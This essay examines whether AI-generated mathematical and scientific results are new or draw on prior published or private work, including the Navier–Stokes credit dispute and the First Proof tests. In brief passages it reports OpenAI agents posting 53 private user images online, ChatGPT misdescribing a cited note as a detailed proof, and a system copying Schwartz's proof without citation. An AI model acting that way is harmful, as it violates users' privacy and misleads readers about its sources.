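The earlier result behind Problem 281, which Erdős and a co-author posed in 1980, was harder to find. In January 2026, an AI system solved the problem with an argument from ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behaviour of systems that change over time. A forum user then noticed that the solution followed immediately from an old theorem by Rogers. Only three later papers seem to cite that theorem, and it doesn't appear to be available online. Feng and colleagues mention 281 as a case where the solution duplicated existing literature, but their table of AI results still lists it among the autonomous solutions.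 Both descriptions are defensible, because the answer was known but the AI's argument was different.

### A problem that had only just been stated properly

The first Erdős problem that AI solved with little human help and without anyone finding an earlier solution was probably 728. It concerns factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. As *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) states the result, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ there are infinitely many triples of whole numbers (a, b, n) such that a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)! and

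C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n.

Barreto and Price obtained the proof of Erdős problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro in early January 2026, and Aristotle formalised it. A forum user searched the literature and found only similar results with similar proofs. Tao wrote that, in most previous cases, people had later found a solution in the literature. He suggested that 728 might be different partly because Erdős had stated the problem incorrectly, and the site's users had reconstructed a sensible version only in the previous few months. Nobody could have published a solution to that exact version under its name before then, so the lack of one is less surprising than it would be for a question that had been clear since the 1970s.

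Barreto himself stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work. Feng and colleagues, who include him, write that the solutions to 728 and two related problems seem to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly describes 728 as a minor open problem that was solved by known methods. The solution was probably a new application of a known method.

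### A different first move on primitive sets

Problem 1196 is harder to dismiss as obscure. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as with {2, 5, 9, 21}. Bloom, in *Erdős Problem #1196*, credits the conjecture to Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi. If every member of a primitive set A is at least x, they conjectured,

Σ 1/(a log a) < 1 + o(1),

where the sum runs over every a in A and o(1) is an error that shrinks to zero as x grows. Jared Lichtman of Stanford, who had proved a related conjecture of Erdős for his doctorate, tried to prove this one and got stuck.

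In April 2026, Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, he had no advanced training in mathematics and did not know the problem's history, so he is unlikely to have supplied the key idea. In the form that mathematicians later gave it, the proof uses a random walk down through divisors:

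1. From a number n, the walk moves to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n. Here Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. From 12, for example, it moves to 6 or to 3 with probability 28% each, and to 4 with probability 44%.
2. Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set.
3. With a suitable random starting point, the walk visits each large number a with probability very close to 1/(a log a).
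4. Adding these up over the whole set gives almost exactly the chance that the walk visits the set at all, which cannot be more than 1.

The von Mangoldt function, Λ, is standard in number theory, and the probabilities in the first step add up to 1 because of a well-known identity. Tao said everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves and "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The model used a formula that was well known in related areas, but nobody had thought to apply it to this type of question. Tao also said that the problem may have been easier than people expected, and that it was too early to judge the method's long-term importance. He and Lichtman, who rewrote the model's poorly written proof, already saw other uses for the method.

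By the standards of the Erdős record, this is strong evidence for a new application of an existing method, because the people most likely to know of an earlier proof had worked on the problem and considered the approach new. But they could not trace how the model arrived at it. Price shared the published summary of the model's reasoning, and a commenter on Bloom's site noted that Λ does not appear in it. Another suggested the model may have chosen Λ because it makes the probabilities add up neatly. Others suspected that luck played a part, since similar walks do not work as well.

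### The unit-distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a much better-known conjecture. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, so that for any ε > 0 it is below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough. To disprove this, the model had to find arrangements of arbitrarily many points with more than n^(1 + δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0.

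The AI's proof used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation, and that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close to that". Jacob Tsimerman, who later took a job at OpenAI, called the construction intimidating. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that he had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture himself, and quotes a colleague of his crediting AI with ingenious ideas.

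The follow-up work is perhaps better evidence of originality than the praise. Within days, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems. Four of them, including Bloom, disproved a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture. If the connection between the two fields had already been familiar, someone would probably have used it earlier. Most experts also believed the original conjecture was true, so an earlier published counterexample would have been big news. None of this rules out an unpublished source, and the tools were certainly in the literature.

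### Hundreds of results at once

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 are much harder to check against the literature. They form 372 families of related results, which OpenAI selected after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Because a family can combine several claims, dividing 372 by 4,000 (about 9%) does not give a success rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the families and special cases for another 27%.

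OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts affected by the sign error a day after the release, and revised fourteen others. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and one updated citation. OpenAI told reporters that it had found the problems in an internal audit, welcomes review and will withdraw manuscripts it cannot fix, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

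These corrections concerned errors rather than prior sources, and press reports up to late November describe no manuscript whose main result had already been published. So soon after the release, that is only weak evidence that the results are new. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Someone who cannot follow an argument is unlikely to recognise it in an older paper.

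On the other hand, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the manuscripts he had looked at were better at citing other authors. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) has begun a closer comparison by listing the earlier results related to each of 38 families, but he says this does not establish who was first.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT has asked OpenAI to publish the list of problems the model failed to solve. A model is more likely to solve problems whose solutions are in its training data, so outsiders could use the list to check whether the solved problems have closer precedents than the unsolved ones. It would also help to know who chose the questions, because a question that nobody had asked before can easily be unsolved without being difficult. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suggested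 that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond to Scientific American's enquiry about this.

### Why a proof checker cannot help

Many of these results have formal proofs in Lean, which show that the results are correct but not that they are new. For example, the GPT-5.2 Pro solution to Problem 397 was formally verified, although the question came from a Chinese test.

Searching Lean's library for the same theorem would not help much either, because mathematicians have formalised only a tiny part of the research literature. Formal proofs also don't help when a problem is badly worded. If the formal statement copies the flaw, a correct proof of it may be trivial, as with many of the 50 answers that Feng and colleagues set aside. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that "nothing in math is totally without precedent". So even after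 a search, specialists have to judge how similar an older argument must be to count as the same one.

### A crystal, a phage tail and fifty research proposals

In the laboratory sciences, a known result can seem new when it is described differently. MatterGen is a Microsoft model that proposes crystals with requested properties. In a January 2025 paper in *Nature*, its developers reported that collaborators had made one of its suggestions, an oxide of tantalum and chromium with the formula TaCr₂O₆. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the sample was a compound first reported in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data.

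MatterGen proposed a crystal in which each metal has its own positions, but in the known compound the two metals share positions at random, so a comparison of the two descriptions could miss the match. Microsoft had acknowledged in its announcement that the metals in the sample were mixed in this way. If Juelsholt is right, the experiment is still evidence that MatterGen can propose a compound that chemists can make, but not that this compound was new.

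Google's AI co-scientist, a system that generates research hypotheses, received part of the answer to a biology question in its input. José Penadés of Imperial College London, who studies pieces of DNA that move between bacteria, asked how one family of them spreads across many species. Within two days, the system ranked first the explanation that his team had reached after years of work but had not yet published. The explanation was that these pieces of DNA acquire tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter.

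Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not. *New Scientist* later reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper by his team, which already described how these pieces of DNA steal phage tails. Penadés replied that everything had been published separately and that the system had put it together. The result is therefore more like Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis than a discovery from nothing, but in this case Penadés' team had chosen the question and supplied a key paper.

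For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written research documents, mostly proposals, and search for existing work with the same ideas. The experts judged that 24% either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed substantially from one, and the researchers behind the earlier papers confirmed these matches. Automatic plagiarism detectors did poorly at finding the matches. The developers of The AI Scientist, one of the systems that wrote the documents, rejected the charge of plagiarism. They told *Nature* that some overlap might call for an additional citation, and that human authors often miss related work too. But even if the overlap was not plagiarism, the overlapping ideas were not new.

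### What a failed search shows

As with a search of training data, the value of a failed literature search depends on how often such searches miss. If π is the probability beforehand that a prior source exists, and h the chance that the search would find it, the probability of a source after a failed search is

π(1 − h) / (π(1 − h) + 1 − π).

Suppose that π is 40%, which is between the 30% from the Erdős wiki and the four out of nine that Feng and colleagues had to reclassify. If the search would find a source 80% of the time, failure lowers the probability to 0.08/0.68, or about 12%. The result depends heavily on the quality of the search:

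| Chance that the search finds an existing source | Probability of a source after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 20% | 35% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 95% | 3% |

A second search of the same quality would lower the 12% probability to below 3% only if it were independent of the first, and two people who use the same search engine tend to miss the same papers. If one in ten prior sources is not online, as seems to be the case for Rogers' theorem, even perfect online searches leave a probability of 0.04/0.64, or about 6%.

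The Erdős cases show why h can be low. The 1981 remark that answers Problem 1089 did not mention Erdős, so searching for his name would not have found it. The solution to Problem 397 was in a forum about school competitions, and much of the solution to Problem 659 was in a blog post. A problem's published wording may also contain a mistake, so the relevant papers answer a different version. People who hope to announce a discovery also have little reason to keep looking once the first search finds nothing.

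The starting probability varies as well. For an obscure problem that a model solves quickly with a standard method, 40% may be too low. For the unit-distance conjecture, the probability must be much lower, because specialists knew the literature well and expected the opposite answer. Literature searches don't cover private conversations or unpublished drafts, which are central to the disputes over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the enzyme system that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover.

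### When people rediscover results

People also repeat earlier work without knowing it. In an extreme case, Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. Sawhney and Sellke write that mathematicians have wasted a good deal of effort on Erdős problems that someone had already solved.

Still, Feng and colleagues say that human results very rarely turn out to be redundant in the way these AI results do. They think many of the AI solutions are so simple that they would have attracted no attention if a person had found them. They even consider it highly plausible that people had already found every AI solution that has no known source, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and never published them because they seemed unimportant. No search could confirm this, and it would be very hard to believe about the unit-distance result, which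 came later.

A mathematician reads only a small part of the literature, so when she reproves an obscure theorem, others will usually accept that she did not know of it. A language model, however, may have trained on most of what is publicly available online, so it is reasonable to suspect that it had seen any solution posted there. The suspicion is weaker if the source is hard to obtain and the model's argument is different. The AI's solution to Problem 281 is therefore better evidence that a model can find an answer on its own than its solution to Problem 397 is, although neither answer was new.

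## What can be settled when the possible source is private?

Mathematicians now type unfinished proofs into AI systems, and the companies behind those systems may train later models on the conversations. An AI system's solution can therefore have an earlier source that outsiders cannot search. This possibility is central to a dispute that began in September 2026 over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

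### The Navier–Stokes dispute

For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f and ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f an outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to whoever settles whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, which here means that speeds grow without bound in a finite time. Its official description allows four answers. Versions A and B would prove that flows with no outside force stay smooth, while C and D would prove that a flow can break down under a smooth force. With ν = 0, these become the Euler equations for a fluid without friction.

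Anyone can write down a flow that breaks down and then calculate the force that would produce it, but keeping that force smooth is hard. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already published. They combine an infinite sequence of flows, or layers, none of which has a singularity by itself, into one flow that does. By 2023 this had worked for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force was not smooth, although the force for each layer was. Similarly, every term in the sum cos x + ½ cos 4x + ¼ cos 16x + … is smooth, but the total has no finite slope at any point.

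Buckmaster and Alpöge started from this work and tried to make the force smooth, with help from Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster says that they put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. After a slow year, they found a singularity for the Euler equations with a smooth force on 15 August, and they had verified the proof in Lean by 22 August. They planned to make the proof readable before publishing it.

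*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. On 1 September, the company's researchers heard rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium Prize problems. They had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and decided to try it on all the open ones. The model ran as groups of agents, which are copies that work at the same time and message one another. The agents could run code and read a cached copy of the internet. Different groups received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem.

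In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a singularity for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof of versions C and D. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean.

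Buckmaster and Alpöge published their results late on 7 September, before they felt ready, and OpenAI published its own the next day. Buckmaster wrote that he had asked the company whether its model had access to the Codex sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI staff told him the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer when he asked again about training. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and was not accusing anyone.

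OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and says they accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It also says it cannot "rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Both statements can be true, because a model can learn from a draft in training without anyone opening that draft later.

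In October, Buckmaster still thought the question of influence was unclear. Audrey Im, a law student who wrote about the dispute in November, also treated it as unresolved.

### Did anyone open the drafts?

A researcher or an agent could have read the drafts while working on the problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort at OpenAI, told reporters that "we did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

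An auditor could test this denial against the prompts, the logs of who opened stored Codex sessions, the 2.7 million messages the agents exchanged on the problem, and the pages the agents read. The auditor could also check the date of the cached internet. A copy from before 7 September could not have included the pair's papers unless someone had leaked them, but it could have included those of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI holds almost all of these records.

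OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. These would show what its staff told the agents, but not what the agents read or what the model had learned in training. A single prompt would show much less. Buckmaster says OpenAI showed him one and told him the model had simply received the problem statement. During the same call, he learned that the team had started with easier problems and had used Codex to write that prompt. The company's published account includes the easier problems and the later guidance.

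Direct access would be the easiest form of influence to investigate. If an independent auditor found no access in complete logs, there would be little reason to keep suspecting it.

### Did the model train on them?

Whether OpenAI may train on a conversation depends on the type of account and its settings. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may use content from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out. By default, it does not train on data from its business and education products or from its API, which lets other companies' software use the models. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company policies, has a July 2026 copy of that rule. Neither Buckmaster's statement nor OpenAI's specifies what kind of account the pair used or its settings.

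Opting out affects only new conversations. Suppose a mathematician discusses a lemma in May from a personal account, opts out at the end of June, and returns to the lemma in July. OpenAI may still train on the May conversation, but not on the July one. If she gives feedback on a July answer, such as a thumbs-up, OpenAI may train on that entire conversation too.

The dates do not rule out training on the drafts. OpenAI began training the new model thirteen days after the pair's breakthrough, and it switched the agents to a further-trained version during the project. An investigator would therefore need to know what data went into each version. Thirteen days may have been too short for the August proof to get into the training data, but the drafts from the preceding months had more time. The drafts could also have reached the model indirectly, through exercises written by an earlier model that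 had trained on them.

The simplest check would be to search the training data for material from the pair's accounts, but OpenAI's method of protecting privacy may prevent this. The company removes names, contact details and metadata from user material before training on it. In September 2026, it disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from users on public websites. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it could not notify those users because its technical approach and privacy policy prevented it from "reassociating" the images with them. Infostart's *Itt a baj, az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája privát felhasználói képeket töltött fel* (2026) also reports that the company says it cannot link the images back to individual accounts.

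If OpenAI treats text in the same way, it may be unable to tell which conversations came from Buckmaster. Its statement that it cannot rule out a contribution would then reflect missing records rather than evidence of one. Keeping a link to each account would make tracing easier but expose users to the risk the company is trying to avoid.

Removing the names doesn't remove the mathematics, so if OpenAI kept the text, it could search for distinctive passages from the drafts without knowing who wrote them. The pair would have to supply the drafts, and OpenAI would have to search its data or let an auditor do it. A match would show that the material was in the training data. Finding no match would be weaker evidence that it was absent, because such searches often miss reworded text.

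Even a match would not show that the drafts had helped. To test that, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without them, and it might need several runs because the agents' work involves chance. Outsiders cannot do any of this because they do not have the model, and membership inference on a single document is close to guessing anyway.

### What did the rumour give away?

OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour prompted its effort, so the dispute is about how much the rumour contained. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to the forced version of the problem after hearing about the pair's work. He considers the choice telling because he knew of almost nobody else working on that version. Bubeck called the allegations in Buckmaster's statement "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*.

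OpenAI's account offers another explanation. The company gave all four versions to separate groups of agents, and two of the four allow an outside force. An investigator could compare the times of the first prompts with the times of any messages about the pair that OpenAI's staff had received, and check when agents moved from one version to another. OpenAI holds the prompts and the records of those moves, and the people who passed on the rumour may have copies of the messages.

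A hint can be useful even if it contains very little information. Choosing one of the six open Millennium problems and one of the four versions takes

log₂ 6 + log₂ 4 ≈ 4.6 bits,

a tiny fraction of what it takes to specify a 166-page proof. But the hint may persuade a company to spend several million dollars on computing, which is what Bubeck estimated that the effort cost. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour that some program has an unknown flaw can be enough for someone to set agents looking for it.

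The rumour was also wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved the Navier–Stokes problem, although they believed they had a proof for an easier version of the equations. The rumour therefore encouraged OpenAI to look for a solution that, as far as anyone has said, did not yet exist. Such a rumour is not a prior source, because it contains no part of the proof.

Private drafts still matter for credit, even if the model never trained on them. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* explains that mathematicians consider it bad form to learn of someone's promising early results and then race to finish first. If companies do this often, people will have a reason to keep their progress secret.

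### How much came from published work?

The proofs and the earlier papers are public, so specialists can study this question without OpenAI's help. European Mathematical Society (2026) describes the strategy of the OpenAI proof as closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. The agents could have known this work from training or found it in the cached internet. Two teams that start from the same papers can produce similar proofs without contact.

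OpenAI argues that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's, and that even the Euler results differ because only the pair's uses an outside force. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the approaches appear to be different", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that Buckmaster disputes this.

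The Navier–Stokes proofs are a better comparison than the Euler proofs, because Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, while its Euler proof did not. The useful detail to compare is how each team kept the force smooth, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not managed that step. If both proofs used the same unusual device there, and no earlier paper contained it, the similarity would be hard to explain by shared reading. If they used different devices, the pair's drafts would be an unlikely source of OpenAI's decisive step, though the drafts might still have made the model more likely to try this approach.

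Hansen's team found that OpenAI's Lean code does not match the argument in its paper, so specialists may have two proofs to compare with the pair's.

### Thom's question about non-sofic groups

Andreas Thom, a mathematician in Dresden, had raised the same issue a month earlier. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Roughly speaking, a group is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set of objects can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. Nobody knew whether every group was sofic until OpenAI announced a counterexample in early August 2026.

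A crucial step in the proof used published work by Thom and Gábor Kun. But OpenAI's announcement claimed there had been "no progress" on the problem in the last decade, and the company revised it after Thom complained. Thom (2026) explains in *On the existence of non-sofic groups* that most people considered other methods more promising, including some based on quantum games. He and a colleague had spent months discussing his own techniques and possible extensions with ChatGPT, so he wondered how the model had come to use them.

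Thom asked Sellke and Bubeck whether his conversations with ChatGPT had been in the model's training data or accessible to it while it worked on the problem. Sellke's whole answer on this point was "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen." After reading OpenAI's more cautious statement about Navier–Stokes, Thom concluded that the answer had been misleading. He could not tell whether Sellke had denied both possibilities or only direct access.

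A categorical denial needs a basis. If OpenAI cannot reconnect its training text with individual users, it could not have checked Thom's case by looking up his account. It might have searched the data for his mathematics, or known that the model's training data included no user conversations, but Sellke gave neither explanation. On 29 June, Thom turned off training on his conversations, but this does not settle the matter either, because the setting does not cover earlier conversations and he cannot verify that the company followed it.

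Thom acknowledges that his techniques were public, and that their use is therefore not evidence that his conversations influenced the model. More exactly, their use is evidence only if the conversations would have made the model more likely to choose them. Suppose that a model would take this route one time in five without the conversations and three times in five with them, and that the chance it had trained on them was 5% to begin with. Seeing the route in the proof would raise that chance to

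(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 14%.

If the published papers alone made the route just as likely, the chance would stay at 5%. An idea that appeared in the conversations but in no paper would be much stronger evidence. Thom has not pointed to one, and he describes the short proof of the crucial step as a very clever use of his theorem that needed no new techniques.

The mathematician Andreas Thom has asked OpenAI to disclose the relevant privacy settings, datasets and model versions, and to explain what it means by de-identified data. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), the company had not publicly addressed his posts by 10 September. InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave The Verge no immediate comment.

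### An enzyme system and four years of laboratory work

A similar disagreement arose in biology. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

If the group's conversations came first and contained the decisive finding, they are a prior source whether or not Anthropic's model used them. An investigator would need the dated conversations and laboratory records from Copenhagen, and the prompts, training data and account settings from Anthropic, to find out whether it did. Both claims could be true, because a system can help with a discovery that also depends on other people's unpublished results.

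Private data may matter more here than in mathematics, because a model cannot derive the result of a new experiment from old papers. Tracing the discovery therefore includes finding out who ran the experiments that showed what the enzymes do, and when the model received the results.

### Why searching the literature does not help

People sometimes respond to these suspicions by searching published work more thoroughly. Let S mean that a private source exists, and F that a search of published work finds no earlier solution. By Bayes' rule,

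P(S | F) = P(S) × P(F | S) / P(F).

A draft in someone's Codex account does not affect what a search engine finds in journals. If the search is equally likely to fail (F) with or without such a draft (S), then P(F | S) = P(F), and a failed search does not change the probability of a private source.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that a published source exists and, independently, a 10% chance that a private one does. If a search that would find an existing published source 80% of the time finds nothing, the chance of a published source falls to about 12%, as in the calculation for Erdős problems, while the chance of a private one stays at 10%. The chance that at least one source exists falls from 46% to about 21%. If a perfect search found nothing, that chance would fall to 10%, and searching more published work could not lower it further.

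Failing to find a published source can make private influence more likely. Suppose someone thinks the decisive idea came from exactly one of three places, and gives 40% to a published source, 10% to a private source and 50% to the model's own work. If a perfect search rules out a published source, the probability of a private source rises to 17% and that of the model's own work rises to 83%. The model's own work is still five times as likely as a private source, because the search provides no evidence for one over the other.

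Only the private records can change that ratio much, and researchers have few legal ways to obtain them. Im points out that copyright protects the wording of a draft but not its ideas, and that patents generally exclude mathematical formulas. Trade secret law might not apply if a court decides that the researcher gave up secrecy by submitting the work to an AI system. The company's terms may also permit it to use the material. Regulators could act against misleading promises about privacy, but a mathematician who only wants to know whether a model was trained on her draft must mostly rely on the company to investigate and publish its findings.

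## Which tests keep the answer out of the training data?

After an announcement, anyone investigating a private source depends on records that the company holds. Researchers can avoid relying on those records by making sure beforehand that the developer could not have collected the answer. They can use an unpublished solution, a question that has no answer yet, or a model trained only on old text. They can also train the same model twice, with and without a suspected source. Most of these tests are good at excluding the answer itself, but it is much harder to exclude an older result from which the answer follows easily.

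### Ten questions with encrypted answers

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten research questions. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), each question arose in the research of one of them, who had solved it with a proof of roughly five pages or less. The answers had never appeared online, in a talk or in any other public forum. The group posted encrypted copies of the answers, which kept them secret while committing the group to them in advance. The public had about a week to try the questions with any AI system before the group released the answers on 13 February.

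The group had tried about twenty candidate questions on commercial models, so the companies received some of the questions early. The mathematicians turned off training on their conversations, but Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for thirty.

In the group's own tests of the final questions, Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced good answers only to questions 9 and 10. Google DeepMind reported that most of the experts it consulted accepted six of its agent's solutions, and OpenAI thought five of its internal model's proofs were probably correct. There is no official score, because the organisers did not grade the entries or verify how much people had helped.

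Three of the ten questions turned out to have a published source for part of the answer:

- *Question 1.* Martin Hairer had posted a note with a very short sketch of the proof on his homepage. ChatGPT cited the note and wrongly claimed that it contained a detailed proof.
- *Question 9.* Joe Kileel had published a closely related theorem in 2024, and the question was a variant of it. The AI's proof differed from his own.
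- *Question 10.* The AI's method was faster than Tammy Kolda's. She then searched for a phrase that described it and found the main idea in an older paper.

So both questions that the public models answered well had a close precedent. Keeping the solutions secret excluded the group's own text from the training data, but not an equivalent idea under another name.

### A second round, with referees

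Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a stricter test that took place between March and June:

1. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system except under "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the provider keeps no copy of the conversation.
2. They tried the problems on several leading models. They dropped one problem because a model reduced it immediately to a published result, and another because a search by a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The models solved none of the ten problems that remained.
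3. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help.
4. Thirty specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

The systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs, built by university teams, that call public models many times. Seven of the ten problems got an acceptable solution from at least one system. The best system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The organisers had chosen problems that the earlier models failed to solve, so these results don't give a success rate for ordinary research problems.

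Nature described the round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Nobody outside the companies inspected the training data, so the problems' absence from it is inferred from the precautions. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) calls the project's problems "genuinely novel mathematics", but the AI's solutions varied greatly in novelty.

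A secret problem can still be solved with a published method, as Richard Schwartz's shows. He had recently proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. For the test, he wrote a version with stretched triangles in place of paper, so that citing his theorem would not be enough. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. One followed parts of his paper line by line, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The problem therefore tested whether systems could apply a published method to a new problem.

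The labels are strong evidence that the system used Schwartz's paper or a text derived from it. The systems could fetch papers during the test, so this one may have read the paper then rather than in training. The organisers required each team to let them publish its logs, which may show whether the system opened the paper.

A problem from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov gives better evidence of originality. Take non-negative weights w₁, …, w_m that add up to 1, and independent random values v₁, …, v_m, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. For which p is

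Pr(Σ wᵢvᵢ ≥ p) ≥ p,

whatever the weights? With three equal weights and p = 0.34, at least two of the three values must be 1. The chance of that is 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.27, so the inequality fails.

Milojević and Sudakov had proved the inequality for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to an almost forty-year-old conjecture about sums of real numbers. The system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University did not find that connection. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k with k at least 6. The result for p = 2/k appears to be new. The attempt cost $712 in computing.

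A correct result that differs from the secret answer cannot be a leaked copy of it. One system also solved a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation with a proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. In both cases, the ideas may still have come from published work. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry, although running one of them on it cost $951.

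Abouzaid and colleagues planned a third batch of problems for August to October 2026. Each batch has to be new because developers can collect the old problems and their solutions once they are public.

### Answers that did not exist at the cutoff

An answer that does not exist when training ends cannot be in the training data, so nobody has to keep it secret. Competition organisers, for example, write new problems every year. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

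A new question can still have an old answer, though. One AIME question from 2025 asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numerals stand for b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56,

b + 7 must divide 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, which add up to 70. An old web page about when b + 7 divides 9b + 7 would give away the answer without containing either numeral.

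Researchers can also draw questions from new papers. Abouzaid and colleagues describe RealMath, a test that automatically collects questions from mathematics and computer science papers that appeared after a model's training cutoff. This produces many questions with little effort, but a result may have been public before its paper was posted. The author may have given a talk about it a year earlier or put it in a thesis. RealMath's answers are also short, which makes them easy to mark but easier to guess than a full proof.

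The cutoff can also be unreliable. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found differences between the cutoffs developers report and the dates when their models' knowledge actually ends. A developer may also update a model after the question appears, and a model with web access can look up an answer published after its cutoff. The safest procedure is to save a copy of the weights before the question exists and run it offline. Outsiders can do this with models whose weights are public, but for closed models they have to trust the developer.

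Every two years, a competition called CASP runs a blind test of protein-structure prediction. Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured, or soon will, but have not published. Teams receive only each protein's sequence of building blocks and have to predict its shape. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 across all the proteins, and 87.0 on the hardest group.

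That second figure is more informative here because the proteins in the hardest group had no usable template. Many other proteins resemble ones with known shapes, and a program can use a known shape as a template, much as three systems used Schwartz's proof. AlphaFold 2 was trained on a large public archive of structures, which provided general information about how proteins fold, but not these answers or close copies of them. Few areas of mathematics have a comparable way to measure how close a new problem is to old ones.

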